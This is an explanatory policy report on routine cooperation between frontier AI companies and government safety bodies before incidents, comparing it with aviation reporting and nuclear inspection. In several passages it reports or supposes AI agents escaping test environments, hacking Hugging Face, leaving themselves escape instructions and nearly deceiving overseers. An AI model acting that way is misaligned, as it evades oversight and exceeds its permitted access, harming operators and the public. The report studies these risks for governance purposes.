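# Routine cooperation between frontier AI developers and government safety bodies before an incident

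## What cooperation before an incident means, and who takes part

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and several governments now run bodies that test those models or assess their risks. Some of the companies let some of these bodies examine models before public release, and also give them technical information and staff time. People disagree about how closely the two sides should cooperate, and how soon. Supporters want cooperation to be routine, meaning that it is agreed in advance and in regular use before a serious incident happens. Opponents think it is too early to settle such arrangements, or doubt that the parties deserve the trust involved.

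"Before an incident" here means before future incidents, since some have already occurred. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision) had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. There will be more incidents, some perhaps much worse, and the dispute is about whether companies and governments should already be in regular contact when they happen.

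### The companies

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses "frontier AI" to mean models that are trained with more computing power than any earlier model and that may threaten national security. Few companies can afford that much computing power, and Belfield estimated that governments could concentrate on five to ten. He added that his proposals would be much less useful if capability stopped depending on ever larger training runs.

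With so few frontier developers, a government can keep a named contact at each one, which makes cooperation practical. The small number also gives each company leverage, because a testing body that falls out with one loses information about much of frontier AI development.

Belfield wrote that, until recently, governments learned about a new model when its maker announced it, or earlier if the maker chose to tell them. Even the maker may not know everything a model can do, because people often discover its capabilities only after training has finished, and sometimes only after release. The finished model therefore has to be tested, and a government that wants to do its own testing before release needs the company to give it access.

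### The public bodies

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

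The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month of 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center was shifting its focus towards the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

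A third name followed in 2026: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name reflects the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). In US documents from late 2026, "SI" means ordinary AI systems.

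The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, covers unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also industry's main point of contact in the US government and is responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

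The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, the Office is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies similar to the British one. An international network links many of these bodies. It began as a network of AI safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, according to NIST's news pages.

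The British institute, the American centre and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Both national bodies were still working on agents that slip their controls in October 2026. The American centre was writing guidance on the problem, and the British institute was helping to plan for agent incidents. A developer might not expect to discuss this with them, because on paper the new names suggest a narrower focus on threats such as chemical weapons and fraud.

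### What they can share

The most obvious thing for developers to share is access to their models. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its public release, as the British and American institutes did jointly in 2024. Testers may get only the chat window that customers will see, or a version with the safeguards switched off, which reveals more about how the model could be misused. Belfield thought that independent testing might eventually require access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Companies have good reason to be careful with the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model.

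Companies can also cooperate by providing information, which doesn't require giving anyone access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. It describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, intended to prevent incidents. This exchange covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and worrying capabilities, for instance in advanced hacking. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority within a set time after something has happened, and it usually runs one way. A government that receives only incident reports will learn about past failures but may not know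 what the next model can do.

People can move between organisations too. A company can lend engineers to help government testers understand a system, and a public body can recruit from the companies, as UK AISI has done despite paying less. Evaluators can also work inside a company. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage their risks effectively, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Byrne (2026), a member of the committee, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

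The fourth thing to share is emergency plans, which set out who calls whom, who can shut a system down, and what evidence to keep. In October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents, the ninth of which is headed "Notify Government". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends, among other things, that companies run drills, agree in advance how to score an event's severity, build ways to cut an agent off quickly, and give affected outsiders a way to contact them.

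Joint rehearsals predate that guidance. According to SecurityWeek, CISA brought more than 50 experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft site in Virginia in June 2024 to work through an imagined attack on an AI system.

Of the four, the plans look the least finished. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. In the United States, more than 400 people attended the NIST workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported that the remaining work included clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that build models, the companies that deploy them and the people who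 use them.

### Once, by agreement, or by law

Any of this can happen just once. A company might invite a testing body to look at one model, or send staff to one exercise, and neither side has any obligation to the other afterwards.

Cooperation can also be standing but voluntary. The two sides keep a standing channel, a route for access or information agreed in advance, with named contacts and rules, but either side may withdraw. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the company and the public testers disagree about whether a model is safe. A better channel might do much to secure access and disclosure. It would do little to secure action after a disagreement, because the two sides are already talking by then and haven't settled who decides.

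The remaining form is a legal duty. In September 2024, Belfield sorted the emerging duties into four groups: companies were to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centres and large foreign computing jobs, and hand over safety test results. In the United States, such duties rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A legal duty can therefore end as abruptly as a voluntary promise, at least when no statute backs it.

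One company can face all three forms at once, with a duty to report incidents in one country and a voluntary testing agreement in another. This mix can discourage informal communication, because an engineer has a reason not to call a government contact if they suspect the call will count as an official notification. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its workshop slides against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations.

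### Incidents, near misses and warning events

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, for example by making a payment nobody authorised. Official definitions divide incidents in different ways. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, from harm caused by a system's misuse or malfunction, such as a model helping a criminal make a biological weapon. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks, but misuse and malfunction needed separate recommendations.

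The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers a narrower category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies count an action as instructed even when the command came from a hostile outsider who hid it in a web page, so they don't treat such an event as primarily a control incident.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent under test might write a program to copy itself to an outside server, and an engineer might happen to notice before the program runs. By this definition, an agent's escape from its test environment is also a near miss if it damages nothing. The three US agencies, however, class such an escape as a control incident because the agent overstepped its operator's limits, and they reserve "near-miss" for events that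 stop short of that. Two organisations using different definitions could therefore publish quite different figures for the same month's events.

A warning event is any incident, near miss or test result that shows a serious danger before the worst harm occurs. Test results are easy to overlook because they can show a danger before anyone has been hurt or any system has misbehaved. For example, evaluators might find, weeks before release, that a model can guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen. A rule that covers only incidents would not oblige the company to tell anyone. The government would learn of the result if its own testers took part in the evaluation, the company had agreed to share such findings, or some wider legal duty applied.

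### Too early, or too trusting

Some objections concern timing. The basic concepts are new and still changing. The October guidance is a first version and leaves an incident severity scale to future work. The Frontier Model Forum cautioned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace an ability to respond. A government that settles on forms, thresholds and contacts now may choose the wrong ones and then use its few experts to administer them.

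The other family concerns trust. A government may wonder what a company is withholding. At the hearing on 30 November, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may worry about who will see its secrets, since the Department of Commerce says the American centre develops and conducts its tests with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

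The public may suspect that the two sides are too close, and fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. UK AISI is not a regulator, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. The UK government's 2025 press release on the institute's change of name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. By October 2026, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder.

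## Why prepare before an emergency, and whether it is too early

The main argument for cooperating early is that, in an AI emergency, a government may need things that take longer to build than the emergency lasts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to a fast-moving threat from AI. It borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for events without knowing the details or the date.

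### One scenario in three stages

Wasil and colleagues divide the work into detection, escalation and response. Detection means that officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means that they recognise the threat is serious and inform senior people. Response means that those people act in time to make a difference.

The study has three main scenarios. In one, a company loses control of a model it is using to speed up its own AI research. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months people find a cheap way round the safeguards that stopped it helping with biological weapons.

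The loss-of-control scenario is the most detailed. The company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model can almost deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find flaws in the software that confines it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they think a less careful rival would overtake them. Over the next few days or months, the model becomes too capable for them to control.

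Employees see the danger first, so detection depends on whether they tell anyone. When the study appeared, President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a company whose researchers noticed the same ability during ordinary work had no duty to report it. Some worried employees in the scenario want to approach the government but don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers, and a hotline whose staff understand AI.

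Even if a call reaches a junior official, escalation can fail because nobody has told the official which agency handles such reports. A senior official may not see the problem either. It is easy to see why a model that helps make a pathogen is a security matter, but the danger of a model that is very good at AI research takes some explaining, which is hard to do in the middle of an emergency.

In an emergency, Wasil and colleagues want the government, within 48 hours, to stop further development of the model involved, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together. Officials will struggle to do that unless they already know where the model runs, who can shut it down, and what law lets them order a shutdown. According to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, the US federal government has no plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

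Wasil and colleagues present the scenario as plausible but don't argue that it is likely. It relies on disputed assumptions, above all that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress very suddenly. But the gaps in detection and escalation don't depend on that assumption. An employee who doesn't know whom to call has the same problem whether the danger is a runaway model or an ordinary security hole. Closer contact would help less with response, because in the scenario the company's leaders know about the danger and carry on. The US government would find out sooner, but somebody would still have to overrule the company's leaders.

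### The argument from lead time

Without the story, the argument has three premises:

1. An emergency may leave a government only days or weeks to act.
2. To act well, the government needs agreements on access, staff with security clearances, tools for testing the model, and officials and engineers who already trust each other.
3. These things take months to build, even in a hurry.

If all of this is true, a government that starts building when the emergency begins will finish too late.

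Real events have moved as fast as the "days or weeks" that Wasil and colleagues estimate. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recounts that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into the AI company Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI had not noticed, according to a Reuters report relayed in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That case supports the premise about speed, but it also shows a limit to what contact can achieve, because a government's contact at OpenAI could not have passed on what the company did not know.

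Some emergencies would unfold more slowly. In the biological weapons scenario, months pass before anyone bypasses the safeguards. Even then, a government can act usefully only before the release, because nobody can recall published weights.

The premise that capabilities take months to build has less support. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that the government could not have the capability ready in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking one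 could cause the whole response to fail.

The research team made these ratings itself, with at most two for each ability, and considers the results tentative. The pattern is still believable, because health and cyber agencies have handled emergencies for decades, while no agency has comparable practice at containing an AI model.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to test AI reliably, so they argued that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. A shortage of time and skill in government can therefore be a reason for stricter duties on companies as well as for closer cooperation with them.

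### The case for waiting

People can favor waiting without believing that AI is harmless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes people in this camp at length but disagrees with them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of ordinary computers. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. On this view, officials who prepare now are guessing which disasters to prepare for.

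Planners may well prepare for the wrong emergency. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues say the resulting preparations failed against COVID-19 because planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the virus. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials derived from them.

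AI may be even harder to plan for because the technology keeps changing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against early, heavy-handed rules based on technical assumptions that may not last. Belfield acknowledged this weakness in his own proposals, which rely on training runs getting larger.

Anthropic once took a similar view of legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that models might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on their own. But it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argues that a law written then would quite possibly have created pointless compliance work and missed the main risks.

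Preparation also takes up specialists' time. A government has few people who can test a frontier model, and every drill or liaison meeting takes them away from testing. Even planning takes many hours. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities in their study because they ran out of working hours.

Another argument for waiting is political. Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding international rules for frontier AI are close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and safety institutions in older industries were often created after an accident. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Someone who accepts this could reasonably conclude that anything agreed before a crisis will be weak, and that reformers should save their effort for when legislators will listen.

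### How far the objection reaches

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting makes the evidence harder to get, because much of it is inside the companies. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government in regular contact with developers could ask about such failures, which is one way to get the evidence the sceptics want. Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, but that comparison is about motives and doesn't improve our understanding of AI's risks.

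The sceptics mostly object to policies that commit a government heavily, whereas a hotline or a monthly interview requires little commitment from anyone. Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, themselves call for incident reporting and monitoring. The objection that it is too early is therefore much stronger against binding technical standards than against standing channels. It still applies to channels to some extent, because an access agreement has to specify which models and tests it covers, and those terms can go out of date just as a law can.

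To avoid repeating the influenza mistake, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments build abilities that are useful in many scenarios instead of planning for the most likely one. The ability to mobilise government institutions ranked at or near the top under most of the rules they compared for setting priorities. It ranked lower when they counted only abilities that can stop a crisis outright. By their rough figures, mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment, though it would help in many others.

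To deal with the uncertainty, Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. But someone has to measure those capabilities, which again requires access to the models.

Amodei now thinks it is time to require outside testing of frontier models. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage such models could do to cybersecurity. He runs a company that the rules would govern, so his views on their content deserve some suspicion. But his account of the timing weakens the case for waiting, because it leaves little time between too early and too late. He thinks detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic settled on asking for transparency instead, and by June 2026 he thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

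Wilkinson and colleagues accept that political will comes mostly after a crisis, and take this as a reason to prepare. Attention soon moves on, so governments have to use whatever is ready. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, they worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. Chatham House also points to an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American-led drafters had the text ready years before it became politically possible for countries to adopt it.

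China has included AI in its emergency planning without waiting for a disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The companies are preparing too. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe and hurrying to educate members of Congress. They saw no chance of regulation passing yet, but wanted to shape whatever passed after a catastrophe. If officials wait until then to plan, they may have little to work from except the companies' ideas.

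### Whether warnings will come, and whether people will act on them

Waiting for an event makes sense only if the event is survivable and its meaning is clear. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The executives she described thought a cyberattack was most likely. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company does not treat the scenarios it rehearses as inevitable.

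In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would leave no chance to recover, so any warning has to come from a weaker system. Models had already tried to deceive people or escape in laboratory tests, and most people dismissed this because it happened rarely and in contrived settings. The danger may also not grow in visible steps, because, they write, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

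They also expect people to misread a warning if one comes. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, developers might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the aftermath of COVID-19, when governments had strong reason to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous but mostly did not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock tends to help whoever has a plan ready. Yudkowsky and Soares want that plan to be a halt to frontier AI development, which is very different from a standing partnership with the companies doing it.

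The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of how people would interpret a warning. Informed people disagreed about what to do, even though OpenAI itself had announced the event. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report that Soares called it a warning not to make models smarter, while Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expected pressure for more rigorous testing and containment before release. Six days later, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

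Smaller warnings may never become public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those contained within their own systems. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites an August 2026 letter in which state attorneys general referred to "red flags" inside OpenAI before the intrusion. One agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's infrastructure.

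A standing channel could bring near misses like that to officials' attention. It would do less to prevent misreading, because officials would first hear about each near miss from a company with a reason to describe it as a bug its engineers had fixed. Officials would need enough expertise of their own to challenge that description.

### A break-even example

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Nobody has the numbers to prove that, but a simple formula shows which numbers matter. Let C be the yearly cost of preparation, p the probability of an emergency in a given year, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of that loss that readiness would avoid. Preparation pays for itself when

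p × r × L > C

In an example with invented figures, C is $80 million, L is $50 billion and r is 2%. Readiness saves $1 billion in each emergency, so preparation pays if p is above 8% ($80 million divided by $1 billion), or roughly one emergency every twelve or thirteen years.

Other values of L and r give very different answers. Wilkinson and colleagues report that WannaCry cost around $8 billion worldwide and that the financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values, though a fall in asset values is a looser measure of loss. The table keeps C at $80 million and shows the yearly probability above which preparation pays.

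| Loss from one emergency | Readiness avoids 0.5% | Readiness avoids 2% | Readiness avoids 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion (WannaCry) | never pays | 50% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 32% | 8% | 1.6% |
| $2 trillion (financial crisis) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

People disagree most openly about p. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' forecasts of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude. The insiders who spoke to Curi would presumably put p far above 8%, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates for human-level AI altogether. Wasil and colleagues say one strength of preparedness is that policymakers don't have to predict precise likelihoods. That is fair when the possible loss is enormous or the preparation is cheap, but for cases in the middle of the table, a government needs at least a rough idea of p.

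The share r gets less attention, although it affects the result just as much. The 2% in the example is a guess. The true figure could be close to zero if the company hasn't noticed the problem or nobody has the authority to act on its reports.

The formula leaves out several drawbacks. Testing may delay useful products, wider access to secrets gives thieves more targets, and close contact may lead to regulatory capture. Wasil and colleagues say that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. That may be true of interviews and drills, but they also suggest confining the most powerful models to data centres cut off from outside networks, which would surely slow some work. The formula also leaves out the benefit that early contact might prevent some emergencies and so lower p.

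It is also about whether to prepare at all, while the timing objection is about whether to start this year or later. Suppose p is 10% and the other figures stay as in the example, so preparing now brings an average net gain of $20 million a year. Suppose also that a government that waited a year would know enough to raise r to 3%, for a net gain of $70 million a year. If starting early locked the government into the poorer arrangement, waiting would be better, because the government would give up $20 million once and gain an extra $50 million every year after that. If officials could revise the arrangement as they learned, starting now would be better, because the government would gain $20 million in the first year and could still reach $70 million a year afterward.

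## Routine safety contact in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have had standing safety channels between industry and government for about half a century, and people who want something similar for AI often cite them. Their history bears on whether governments can build such channels before a disaster and whether close contact leads regulators to serve the industry.

### Aviation's confidential reports

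On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

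The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975 but got little from it. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA acknowledging that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. The FAA therefore agreed to fund the system and asked NASA, the space agency, to run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

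Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can file reports online or by post. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the reports are handled. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they spot a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. They combine reports of the same event and pick some for fuller analysis, which may include phoning the reporter. Afterwards they return the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. They add the anonymous version to a public database and destroy the original. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

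People who file reports are protected by confidentiality. In a circular it has since replaced, the FAA promised not to ask for the reports and said there had been no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years. Federal rules also forbid the FAA to use a report in disciplinary action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The second is a waiver of penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

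- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Reporting can therefore help a pilot a good deal if they strayed from an assigned altitude by mistake, but not if they did so on purpose. NASA passes reports of accidents, and of crimes such as drug running, to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

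The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. The total now exceeds 2.3 million. NASA says the system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Analysts issued 36 alerts that month. The system has not always had enough staff to process so many reports. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in an older article that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only about 20% of reports were fully processed.

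NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports is little help, because reporting is voluntary and the waiver gives people a reason to do it. Some individual fixes are easy to trace, though. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. But the analysts can only pass on warnings and have no authority to make anyone act on them.

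### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on having its own staff at reactor sites. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to the summary of *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In June 1974 officials began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the reactors and covered four sites between them.

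According to Callan (1997), *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, the staff compared five options in 1977, ranging from the existing visits to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day. They recommended full-time inspectors on site, and the commissioners approved the plan that June. The first 20 took up their posts in fiscal year 1978.

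The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. They read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, check that the plant has fixed known problems, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They are also the first to assess an incident for the agency. The NRC's inspection manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without cover. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends or holidays, and avoid a predictable schedule.

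Federal regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, require a nuclear plant's owner to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identity, security and radiation checks. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Congress worried early on that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from socialising with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant, at first to three years and from 1981 to five. In 1984 the commissioners dropped the fixed limit after auditors pointed out that an inspector needs one to two years to get to know a plant. The NRC restored the five-year limit in 1988 and later raised it to seven. In September 2025 the commissioners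 raised it to ten because they could not fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length*).

Each increase gave up some protection against capture to gain experience or make recruitment easier. Callan found that in November 1997 the average junior resident had been at their current site for only 1.36 years, so many were presumably still learning how the plant worked. That year 39 residents, about 22% of the total, left the programme.

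Even with resident inspectors on site, the NRC has missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had suspected a problem with plants of this type and had considered ordering an earlier shutdown, but it let the owner run the reactor until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the owner financial harm. The resident inspectors had the access they needed, but the pressure to wait affected their superiors.

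Regulators can also cut inspections when nothing goes wrong. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with earlier ones and proposed security changes, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by the plants' improved record. The agency kept two resident inspectors at each plant. According to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, inspectors will still spend over 1,200 hours a year. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises the industry, adds that plant owners will eventually run the mock attacks that test plant security, with the NRC observing. Newer types of reactor may have no resident inspectors.

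Before the vote, CNN reporter Nilsen quoted former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. Macfarlane thought the agency had already lost its independence, and compared this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, when regulators let the plant's owner inspect itself. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the cuts probably wouldn't lead to another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but that inspectors might miss things. The agency's defence is reasonable to a point, since inspections that rarely find anything use up scarce staff, but inspectors may find little partly because plants know they are coming.

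### The industry's own institute

On 28 March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and recommended that the nuclear industry set its own standards of excellence. NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says that companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident.

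INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced people from other power companies, who watch the work, grade the plant and discuss the results privately with its managers. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the industry's insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor grade pays more for insurance.

The companies had good reason to let outsiders in. After Three Mile Island, they knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Many also sold electricity only in their own regions, so an engineer from another company was hardly a competitor. Morgan Lewis credits INPO, the plant owners and the NRC together for the high safety of American reactors, and their contributions are difficult to separate. Secrecy makes managers candid with INPO, but it also prevents the public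 from checking INPO's work.

### Which came first

| Institution | Earlier planning | Accident that prompted it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Hearings in 1958 raised the need for incident data | TWA 514, December 1974 | April 1976 |
| NRC resident inspectors | Trial from June 1974, approval in June 1977 | None | Fiscal year 1978 |
| INPO | None of note | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Late 1979 |

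The resident inspectors are a counterexample to the view that safety institutions come only after disasters. They were also the easiest of the three to create, because the NRC already had inspectors, a budget and legal power over the plants, and it moved some of its people closer to the reactors. Most of the expansion came after the Three Mile Island accident. In November 1979 the GAO described plans for 174 residents by the end of fiscal 1981, and the accident may well have made the funding for them easier to get.

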